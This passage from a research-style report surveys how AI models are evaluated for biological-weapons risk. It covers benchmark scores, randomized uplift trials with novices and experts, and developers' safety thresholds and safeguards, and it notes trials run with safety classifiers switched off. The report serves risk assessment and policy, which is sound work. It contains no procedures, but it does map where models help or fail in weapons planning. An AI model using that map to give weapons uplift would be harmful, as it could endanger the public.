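| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 57.8% |

GPT-5.5 outscored every virologist who had taken the test. SecureBio had seen only one other model do that, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Since then, comparing models with individual experts has no longer been able to show further progress, although scores have kept rising. From o3 to GPT-6 Astra, the score rose 14 points in 17 months, or about ten points a year.

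The last few points are hard to interpret because newer models refuse more questions. OpenAI's run gave Astra 55.8% if refusals count as wrong answers and 63.1% if they count as right ones, while SecureBio's 57.8% leaves refused questions out. On a separate test of tacit knowledge, which OpenAI built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, Astra scored 63% with refusals marked wrong and 90% with them marked right, so whether it beat the experts' mark of 80% depends on how refusals are counted. Leaving out refusals can also mislead. Claude Opus 4 has one of the highest scores on SecureBio's test about high-concern human pathogens, but it refused more than 90% of the questions, and the few it answered may have been easier.

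A better general model is not always better at biology. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on World-Class Bio, a set of questions on topics that only a handful of specialists know, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Its successor Astra, which had the highest ECI score of any model until November 2026, scored about 62%. The two models scored about the same on the human-pathogen test.

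### Where models still trail experts

ProtocolQA, part of LAB-Bench, tests whether a model can fix a mistake inserted into a published laboratory procedure. By April 2025, o3 had scored 78% on the original multiple-choice version, close to the expert average of 79%. OpenAI uses a harder version, in which the model must write its own answer. It gave the 108 questions to 19 scientists with doctorates and used their 80th-percentile score, 54%, as its baseline. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 43.8% in early 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%, or 45.4% with refusals counted as correct, so models have made no clear progress on this test in 2026.

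This is weaker evidence of a gap in ability than it looks. The test has only 108 questions, so a different selection could easily move a score by nine points in either direction. The mark is roughly the score of the fourth-best of the 19 scientists, so a model below it might still beat most of them. Astra also scored 48% on TroubleshootingBench, a similar OpenAI test based on unpublished procedures that scientists had used themselves, while the 80th-percentile expert scored 36%. It would be strange if a model could repair obscure procedures but not famous ones, which suggests that something about ProtocolQA's questions or grading is holding scores down. Ho and Berg had already doubted whether ProtocolQA's artificial mistakes resemble real ones, and pointed out that anyone could look up the correct published procedure.

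Models have more obvious trouble with tasks that have several connected steps. The UK AI Security Institute asked them to design plasmids, small rings of DNA commonly used in genetic engineering. By late 2025, models could find the necessary sequences in online databases but struggled to complete a design from start to finish, sometimes because they joined the pieces in the wrong order.

### Specialised design models

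Biological design models are improving separately, and tests like the VCT do not measure that progress. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using models trained on DNA to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. This is a real advance in design, but it is weak evidence about human viruses, and specialists did the work. The Frontier Model Forum warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that AI agents may increasingly coordinate several such tools across a project. Results so far are mixed. SecureBio asked a version of GPT-6 Astra without safeguards to rebuild published biological AI models from the papers describing them, and its copies reached 83% of the originals' performance, up from 69% for GPT-5.6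 Sol. But Astra fell short of the provisional marks on all of OpenAI's four current tests of biological design. On one, predicting how well variants of a gene-therapy virus will assemble, it scored 0.528 against a mark of 0.600, about the same as Sol's 0.529.

### Could a forecaster have dated the crossing?

Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2023 had wanted to predict when models would pass the experts on the UK AI Security Institute's biology test. The models of 2022 had scored about 23%, and the experts 38%. The ECI formula from the previous section can be rearranged to give the gain in ability that separates two scores:

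gain = [ln(0.38 / 0.62) − ln(0.23 / 0.77)] / α ≈ 0.72 / α

Here α is the test's slope. Before April 2024 the ability of frontier models was growing by about 0.35 units a year. Counting from the end of 2022, the predictions are:

| Slope | Gain needed | Time needed | Predicted crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 2.1 years | January 2025 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 1.0 year | January 2024 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.7 years | September 2023 |

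A model first passed the experts at the beginning of 2024, so a slope of 2 gives almost exactly the right date. The forecaster could not have known to choose that slope, but could have ruled out a slope of 3, since no model had passed the experts by the end of 2023. That would have left a window of about a year, which is a respectable forecast.

The same method predicts later scores poorly. General ability grew faster after April 2024, and by mid-2025 it was about 0.95 units higher than at the start of 2024. A slope of 2 predicts a best biology score of about 80% at that point, but the institute found about 61%. A slope of 1 gives the right score for 2025 but puts the crossing a year too late, so no single slope fits both. Biology may have improved more slowly than general ability after 2024, or some questions may have had disputed answers that kept scores down. SecureBio noticed a few VCT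 questions on which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer key. The exercise also makes forecasting look easier than it would have been in 2023, when a forecaster would have had neither the institute's results nor an estimate of how fast general ability was growing.

Even this rough method stops working once a test saturates. If the slope is again 2 and ability grows by 0.55 units a year, the average rate in the previous section, a score takes about four weeks to rise from 50% to 52% but about a year to rise from 97% to 99%. On the biology part of WMDP, which has 1,273 questions, two percentage points is about 25 questions, so a similar number of errors in the answer key would be enough to hide a year of progress.

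### What a test score leaves out

The tests measure only part of what someone would need. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of hundreds of papers. The review's main theme is how far test results are from an estimate of real-world risk. Turner, a data scientist with about 15 years in and around biodefence, also covers trials with people, screening of DNA orders and developers' safety policies. SecureBio says its own test, the VCT, does not measure how hazardous a model is, because it covers standard methods that virologists use every day for legitimate work.

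Ho and Berg argue that a low score is more informative than a high one. A model that fails the questions probably could not help much with a weapon, but one that passes might not be able to either, because laboratory work has difficulties that no written question can measure, such as manual skill. Ho and Berg think sceptics may overstate the importance of manual skill, because expert virologists do not seem to consider it a much bigger obstacle than the others, and because some tacit knowledge can be put into words. Access to a well-equipped laboratory is a separate obstacle, which the tests barely address.

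The tests also don't cover long projects. A VCT question presents a single problem and includes the details needed to solve it. In a real project, problems come one after another over weeks or months, and an early mistake may not show until much later. If a project involved ten problems and a model's advice solved each one 90% of the time, all ten would be solved only about 35% of the time. Someone who notices a failure can try again, which improves the odds considerably, but people learn to notice failures through experience.

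A beginner also has to know what to ask, and the virologists who wrote the VCT's questions already knew which details mattered. SecureBio accepts that asking such detailed questions takes some expertise, but argues that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can get a beginner far enough to become stuck, which is where the VCT starts. The UK AI Security Institute tried to reduce the problem by wording its image questions as a novice might.

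Access to a capable model also doesn't ensure that people will use it well. SecureBio asked some of the virologists who had taken the test whether a model that matched their performance would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but none was using language models at work. The novices in Scale AI's study had AI help but scored only 28% on the VCT, about half what the latest models scored alone.

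## Trials of people working with AI

In the earliest trials of how much a model helps people, participants only wrote plans for an attack. Since then, researchers have had beginners do work in real laboratories, and developers have run exercises with trained biologists.

### Two planning studies from 2024

In January 2024 the research organisation RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest. They asked 36 people, including experts, students and novices, to plan a hypothetical biological attack in small teams. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Each person could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks, and judges scored how workable the plans were. Teams with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams and teams with the other scored slightly higher,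 but neither difference was statistically significant. All the plans had flaws that made success very unlikely.

OpenAI published a larger study in the same month, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken some university biology, and gave half of each group GPT-4 as well as the internet. Participants answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and graders marked the answers out of 10. Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness than those with only the internet. Among students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points. None of these differences was statistically significant.

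RAND concluded that the models it tested did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. OpenAI described the uplift from GPT-4 as mild at most, but treated the result as a reason for more research.

Those conclusions were reasonable but limited. RAND's participants used public versions of the models, which often refused to help, so the result reflects the safeguards as well as the models' ability. OpenAI avoided this problem by using a research version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions, but with 25 biologists in each group, its study was too small to establish or rule out a gain of nearly one point on a ten-point scale. No participant in either study had to carry out a procedure. Both studies also came before the first reasoning models, so the models they tested were soon well behind the frontier.

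### The Active Site trial

The largest test of novices in a real laboratory was a randomised controlled trial that Active Site ran with 153 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Most participants were undergraduates, and about half were studying biological sciences, but nobody had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques.

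The researchers assigned 76 people to work with the internet alone and 77 to work with the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, all with their safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models, followed by 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks, or 156 hours in total.

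Participants attempted five tasks that together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They practised measuring small volumes of liquid with a pipette, grew human cells, assembled pieces of DNA, produced a virus and measured RNA. The virus was adeno-associated virus, which cannot replicate by itself. Staff told participants what to achieve, but participants had to find their own methods, work out how to use the equipment and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

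The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether someone completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling the DNA) and virus production. Slightly fewer people managed this with AI than without it. Active Site gives the success rates for the individual tasks:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% |
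| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant, though cell culture came closest. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. But the researchers made so many comparisons that one or two would likely be significant by chance.

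The evidence that AI helped people make progress is better. The AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed every step except the last step of cloning. People must pass the earlier steps to reach the later ones, so the results for each step are not independent. A statistical model that accounts for this estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

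People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but some barely used the models. About 40% never uploaded an image, even though a photograph can be the easiest way to ask what went wrong with an experiment. Heavy users were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture than light users. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

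### What nine successes can show

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four of the 77 with AI and five of the 76 without. Dividing one success rate by the other gives the *risk ratio*:

(4 / 77) / (5 / 76) ≈ 0.79

Taken at face value, the result means AI made success about a fifth less likely. But if two more people in the AI group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18, suggesting that AI made success about a fifth more likely.

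The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, those limits correspond to success rates of about 1.6% and 17% with AI. The results are therefore compatible both with AI seriously hindering novices and with AI making them more than twice as likely to succeed.

If AI doubled the success rate from 5% to 10%, a trial of this size would produce, on average, about four successes without AI and eight with it. But about one time in seven, the AI group would by chance have no more successes than the other group. Active Site's main result would therefore not be very surprising even if AI had a large effect.

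Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes than the trial produced. They chose its size by assuming that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. Forecasters also expected a larger effect than the trial found. At the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised the success rate to about 17%.

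A few able participants also strongly influenced the main result. People could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, so anyone who succeeded at both cloning and virus production had completed all three core tasks. In the internet group, 18% succeeded at cloning and 12% at virus production. If the two outcomes were independent, about 2% would have succeeded at both, but 6.6% did. The same people tended to succeed at each task, and random assignment could easily have put one or two more of them in one group than in the other.

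Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimates that AI would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. For the three core tasks together, it estimates a ratio of 1.3, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

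These are probably the most useful figures from the trial, because they draw on hundreds of attempts at tasks rather than nine successes. But the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, and it assumes AI has a broadly similar effect on different tasks. Even so, the data are hard to reconcile with an average effect as large as fivefold. They best fit a modest benefit for novices using mid-2025 models.

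### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by Scale AI and SecureBio, found a much larger effect when novices worked only at a computer. It tested 57 people on eight sets of biology questions and computing tasks. Ten participants from non-scientific fields, such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one longer computing task, with or without AI. The longest tasks had a 13-hour limit. Participants with AI could use several models at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which were also available in Active Site's trial.

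AI raised the novices' accuracy about 3.4-fold, from about 5% to over 17%, after adjusting for differences between people and questions. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times as accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without. On a test about human pathogens, they scored 41% with AI and 10% without. Novices with AI beat the experts' average on three of the four tests that had one, although the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

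The difference between this result and Active Site's is probably not just chance. The 95% interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87. Starting from an accuracy of 5%, the lower limit corresponds to a risk ratio of about 2.4, only slightly below the upper limit of Active Site's pooled estimate, 2.62. The two results are therefore compatible only if the true effect was near the bottom of this range and the top of Active Site's.

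The computer study has its own weaknesses. Only ten people answered the written questions, and they alternated between conditions in a fixed order rather than a random one. Some people found a few of the public questions and their answers online. The researchers also could not rule out that people in the control condition used AI elsewhere. None of this seems enough to explain a fivefold difference on the virology test, since secret use of AI in the control condition would have made the difference smaller.

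Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs that the models' safeguards had hindered participants. About 90% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. But most of the questions tested legitimate scientific knowledge, and models often answer such questions, so this does not show that 90% of people could get help with a weapon.

### Why laboratory work gave a different answer

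Because experts write the test questions, a novice can pass one to a model and copy the reply. On a test of molecular biology, the best model working alone scored 49%, while novices with AI scored 25%. Much of the novices' gain therefore came from giving the questions to a system that could answer them better, and the novices failed to use some of the models' ability. But in a laboratory, a beginner whose cells are dying has to notice the problem and decide what might matter before asking a model anything.

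Active Site's internet group also had more time to find good information without AI. Someone who can't answer a question in half an hour may be able to after several days of reading and watching videos. One result from the computer study suggests that AI gives less uplift to people who already have a good source and time to study it. On a long virology task, the researchers gave all the participants the published paper they needed. Novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it, so the usual advantage of having AI disappeared. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

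Beginners also struggle to recognise bad advice. When novices with AI said they were completely certain of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for equally certain novices without AI. Mistakes do more harm in a laboratory than on a test, because wrong advice can waste several days and spoil later steps. In Active Site's trial, the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for cloning. People with AI requested their materials sooner, but they were no more likely to request the right ones.

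Active Site's results suggest that AI's benefit may depend more on what the model is good at than on whether a task requires knowledge or manual skill. The largest gain was in cell culture, which depends heavily on careful handling and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. There was no gain in cloning, which requires analysis to choose the right DNA fragments. The models of 2025 could give clear step-by-step instructions for cell culture but were unreliable at the sequence analysis that cloning required.

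The cell culture result also suggests that tacit knowledge is a smaller barrier than many people assume. Hong and colleagues expected the task to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the internet group succeeded without a teacher or AI. Most people failed at cloning and virus production, however, so a forecaster who treats "laboratory skill" as one obstacle would miss how much difficulty varies between tasks.

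A smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, tested an earlier model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes how ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein over about three days. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1, and the other five could use only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with AI succeeded, compared with one person without it.

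If AI had no effect, a result at least this favourable to AI would still occur by chance about 26% of the time. Staff also helped people who became stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had succeeded. The paper reports three of five for the internet group, but the individual attempts it describes add up to two. The study therefore cannot settle whether AI helps, and its researchers describe it as a pilot.

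The pilot is more useful for its observations of how people used the models. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could take video and audio. It repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The volunteers found this version distracting and mostly went back to text. In later sessions, o1 did not have this problem, but its answers were often so long that people lost time reading them. Better models could avoid mistakes like the red button. Long answers may be easier to fix, since a developer could design a version that gives beginners one instruction at a time.

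### Trials with specialists

Developers began running their own uplift trials before the Active Site results came out. Zhang and colleagues report that earlier uplift studies had only about eight to ten participants. They also describe Anthropic's trials of its Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 models, which found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon. In 2026, Anthropic's published exercises focused on people with doctorates, partly to find out whether a model could help them with something new.

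Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or defence work had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Specialists marked each procedure against a list of 18 critical failures, any one of which would guarantee failure of the work. Six procedures came from people with only the internet, ten from people using Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve from people using Mythos Preview.

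Procedures written with Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic had said in advance that it would consider an average below 1.8 notable. Participants with Mythos Preview scored significantly higher than the internet-only group, with about 64% of the marks compared with 37%. But nobody wrote a complete procedure, and the best one had two critical failures.

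These averages are an unreliable measure of progress. In an earlier trial, people using the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than those using Opus 4.6, although they had four days instead of three to complete their 16 hours of work. The groups were also small. A procedure with two critical failures will fail if followed exactly, just as one with six will. Cutting the average from six to two would matter mainly because a capable person might find and repair the last two.

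Mythos Preview did about as well without a human partner. In five runs with only software tools, it produced procedures with an average of four critical failures. The trained biologists, like the novices in the computer study, added little to what the model could do alone.

Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to explore with the model how someone might develop a weapon, and to rate its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two biology experts gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. Several said the model helped most in areas where they knew least. One warned that this could be partly an illusion, because people are worse at spotting mistakes outside their own field.

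OpenAI's 2024 study seems to contradict this, since biologists gained more from GPT-4 than students did. Both findings could be true if the people who benefit most are trained scientists working just outside their specialty, who can judge the replies but lack many of the facts. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. None of these studies was large enough to test the idea properly.

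In another exercise, ten biologists with doctorates used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic attack. Outside graders found no plan that was both heavily improved by the model and likely to work. The model tended to elaborate on a user's bad idea instead of challenging it, and to suggest complicated approaches over simple ones. By contrast, Anthropic reports that real experts could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios. The model lacked judgement about which ideas were worth pursuing, and having many accurate facts does not provide that judgement.

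Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, on November 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable, but only organisations approved for work such as biomedical research and cybersecurity can use it. Zvi quotes the results of Mythos's expert trial from the system card. Teams of participants had 16 hours to work on one of two scenarios, involving either bacteriophages or rare-earth elements.

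Graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without Mythos 5.2, which suggests that it saved about 13 working days. The equivalent estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 working days. Thirteen of the 16 people on the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 on the rare-earth scenario said they could not have finished in time without the model.

The reports were much less impressive as plans. The highest-rated one came from a team of bacteriophage experts, and no report in these exercises, with this model or earlier ones, had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited research that was only superficially relevant and treated small variations on existing work as more original than they were. It was very good at literature review and computational analysis, but poor at recognising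 which technical details mattered.

The saving of 13 days is also only the graders' estimate. They imagined how long the work would have taken without the model, and nobody tested this by giving a comparable team 15 days without it. The participants' own views are weak evidence too. In Active Site's trial, the people most convinced that AI would help were those who did not have it. Estimates of time saved also vary widely between exercises. For Claude Mythos 5, an earlier and less capable model, graders reportedly put the equivalent figure at about 72 working days. The tasks or the graders' assumptions must have differed, so the numbers do not form a trend.

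Some of the low feasibility scores may reflect easily fixed problems, as teams reported significant trouble with the software around the model and with its use of tools. The failures of judgement look more fundamental, because they also appeared with Mythos Preview seven months earlier. Zvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably cannot yet replace the rare experts needed for novel weapons, but doubts that exercises like this would show when a model was about to overcome its weaknesses.

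All these exercises ended with a written plan. No published trial appears to have measured how much AI helps trained biologists do laboratory work, so the evidence is thinnest for people who have laboratory skills and could act on good advice.

### Running trials fast enough

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, writes in an essay for METR that four new frontier models appeared during the trial's eight weeks. Participants could use two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but only towards the end. A company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too little time for a trial like this. Setting up the Active Site trial took four people more than a year, and the results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session.

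By November 2026 the trial was well out of date, since the strongest model participants had used was about 24 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The trial provides little direct evidence about the uplift from a model that much stronger, but it does provide a baseline. Researchers now know that about 7% of such novices complete the core tasks with the internet alone, so they can plan a larger or easier trial. Righetti suggests that a future gain of 15 percentage points, for example, would now be much easier to interpret.

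Righetti recommends running trials about twice a year and using them to check what benchmark scores mean in practice. Between trials, developers would use benchmarks to test each new model. This approach works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it cannot do once people have downloaded an open-weight model. Righetti also argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because developing them can take months.

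The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. Most of the trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model is relatively cheap once researchers have recruited the participants. Righetti considers skilled staff a greater constraint than money, especially people who can run a large study day to day. Trials with teams of experts would be harder still, because experts are difficult to recruit, success at a novel task is hard to define, and the research itself could produce dangerous information.

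Righetti leaves open whether trials understate or overstate how much AI can help people outside them. They could understate it because participants have not learned to use the models well. Those who never uploaded an image may have missed some of the most useful help, and four hours of training is little compared with months of practice. After a model's release, other developers may also build tools that make it more useful to beginners. For these reasons, Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

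A trial could overstate real ability because it removes obstacles. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the work and let people do the tasks separately. It also paid participants by the hour to keep coming back. Someone working alone and in secret would have to arrange everything without attracting attention, and would normally face safeguards that the trial had switched off. Helping that person complete one task might make little difference to the whole project.

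Repeating the trial with newer models would show whether novices' results improve along with benchmark scores. Active Site says it is committed to repeating the study and wants to extend the method to doctoral students and biological design tools. As of early December 2026, no repeat with 2026 models appears to have been published.

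## Developers' decisions on whether a threshold has been reached

A company with a finished model cannot wait for another trial like Active Site's before deciding whether to release the model and which safeguards to add. Since 2023, the leading developers have tried to settle part of that decision in advance by writing down which abilities would require stronger protection. When a developer announces that a model has reached such a threshold, or might have, the date of the announcement is not necessarily when the danger arrived.

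### From a feared ability to a written threshold

These policies began as if-then commitments, in which a developer names an ability it fears and promises certain safeguards if a model turns out to have it. People who disagree about when the ability will arrive can still agree on how to respond if it does. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its policy had led it to build better classifiers for blocking dangerous content, because it needed them to meet its own standard for chemical and biological risks.

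The companies differ in how they define dangerous help to non-specialists. The definitions below come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) and the framework Google DeepMind adopted in February 2025.

| Developer and threshold | Who gets the help | What it lets them do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon, and deploy it |
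| OpenAI, "High" | Novices with basic relevant training | Create biological or chemical threats |
| Google DeepMind, "CBRN uplift 1" | Actors with few resources | Become substantially more able to cause a mass-casualty event |

Anthropic's definition includes deploying a weapon and OpenAI's does not, so a model could reach OpenAI's threshold first. None of the definitions contains a number. Anthropic requires "significant" help and OpenAI "meaningful" help, and readers could disagree about whether the Active Site trial's pooled estimate, a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, would qualify. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is not very worried by gains of that size, but would worry about a speed-up of ten times or more, and above all about people becoming able to do things they otherwise could not do at all.

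### Testing intervals and safety margins

A model's ability rises throughout training, but developers test it only now and then, so it could cross a threshold between two tests. Anthropic's first policy dealt with this by combining a testing interval with a safety margin. The company would test after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, and at least every three months. It would also design the tests to give a warning when a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous ability. If a test gave no warning, the next would come within a fourfold increase, before the sixfold margin ran out.

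At the growth rates Ho and colleagues estimated, training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and better algorithms add another factor of six, so effective compute grows about 27-fold a year. A fourfold increase then takes about five months and a sixfold increase about six and a half, so a company that tested on schedule would have at least six weeks between a warning and the danger. If progress were twice as fast, it would have about three weeks.

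The scheme did not last. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, which delays a test's warning. In one area, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin because its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence, so it relied on rough predictions instead.

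Anthropic then extended the interval from three months to six, because the short deadline had led teams to rush. It also dropped the fixed margin and stopped naming specific tests in advance. Instead, it would have to make a positive case that each model was far enough below the threshold.

A safety margin is a forecast of how much more training would produce a dangerous ability. In 2024, Anthropic concluded that nobody could yet make that forecast precisely, even though it had its own models, private test results and a strong reason to get the answer right. Outsiders who use public trends to estimate when a threshold will be reached have much less evidence.

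### The decisions of 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, it decided that the model did not need the stronger protections of its ASL-3 standard but acknowledged that models in the near future might. The company then began preparing those protections, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, saying it had "not yet determined" whether the model required them. Its policy at the time did not require it to determine this first, because a model needed the protections if it had reached the threshold or if the company had not shown that it was far enough below. Anthropic later explained that, because test results had been improving, it "could no longer confidently rule out" that its best model would help people with basic science backgrounds develop biological weapons.

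The protections included classifiers that screen conversations as they happen, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. The classifiers were meant to block extended, multi-step help with a weapon, not isolated facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

On 18 June 2025, before it had a model to classify as High in biology, OpenAI wrote that it expected "upcoming AI models" to reach that level. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk that AI could aid in biological* (2025) reports that Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, expected some successors of o3 to be the first. OpenAI still placed o3 below High, although the model had outscored 94% of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test two months earlier. The company admitted that its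 assessments depended on hard-to-test assumptions about weapons development, but it considered it unacceptable to wait for an attack before deciding how much protection was enough.

The prediction came true 29 days later, on 17 July, when OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and classified it as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the classification precautionary. It treated GPT-5 the same way in August. The June warning is less impressive as a forecast because OpenAI also made the decision that fulfilled it, and may have had early results from the next model when it wrote the warning.

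Google DeepMind's framework adds an "alert threshold" below each dangerous level, so that the company examines a model more closely before it becomes dangerous. On 1 August 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for CBRN uplift 1 and needed further evaluation to determine the actual risk. This was a weaker statement than OpenAI's, because Google did not treat the model as having reached the dangerous level itself.

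All three announcements came within about ten weeks. This timing is good evidence that by the summer of 2025 developers were no longer reassured by tests that had reassured them in 2024, but much weaker evidence that models first gained the ability that summer. The companies relied on similar kinds of test, and several of those tests were saturating at the same time. Each announcement also made the next one easier, because a company that adds restrictions loses fewer customers if its competitors have done the same.

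### Anthropic's decisions on known weapons in 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic completely rewrote its policy, which had committed the company to keeping risk from its models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that this commitment could backfire, because if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company does not promise to follow those industry-wide recommendations alone.

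The rewrite also put less weight on a yes-or-no verdict for each threshold. Anthropic now regularly publishes Risk Reports that estimate the overall risk from all its models, taking safeguards into account. Each new model's system card still includes a judgement on CB-1 and CB-2.

The judgements on CB-1 have become firmer. hugobowne's *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, gives the verdict as "likely crossed". For Claude Mythos 5, released in mid-2026, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat the model as having" CB-1 capabilities, and it used almost the same words for Claude Opus 5 in July. In September, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 has them.

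Anthropic took about 16 months to go from being unable to rule out the ability to saying that a model had it. The models improved a great deal in that time, so the September statement does not show that Opus 4 had already reached the threshold. The statement also rests mostly on benchmarks and specialists' opinions, because Anthropic published no laboratory trial in 2026 that measured how much its newest models help beginners. The firmer wording may partly reflect the fact that Anthropic already had the CB-1 safeguards in place, which left it little reason to avoid concluding that a model had reached the threshold.

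### The new definition of CB-2

Anthropic has changed its higher threshold more than once. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. By early 2026 the threshold was called CB-2 and covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors to produce novel weapons. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* describes that version as focused on moderately resourced teams with expert support.

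Anthropic adopted the current wording on 26 May 2026, and its August Risk Report applied it. A model now reaches CB-2 only if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to developing novel weapons. Anthropic spells this out in some detail:

- The user is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes.
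- With the model, the team could do everything from designing the agent to deploying it.
- Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people.
- The weapon could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19.

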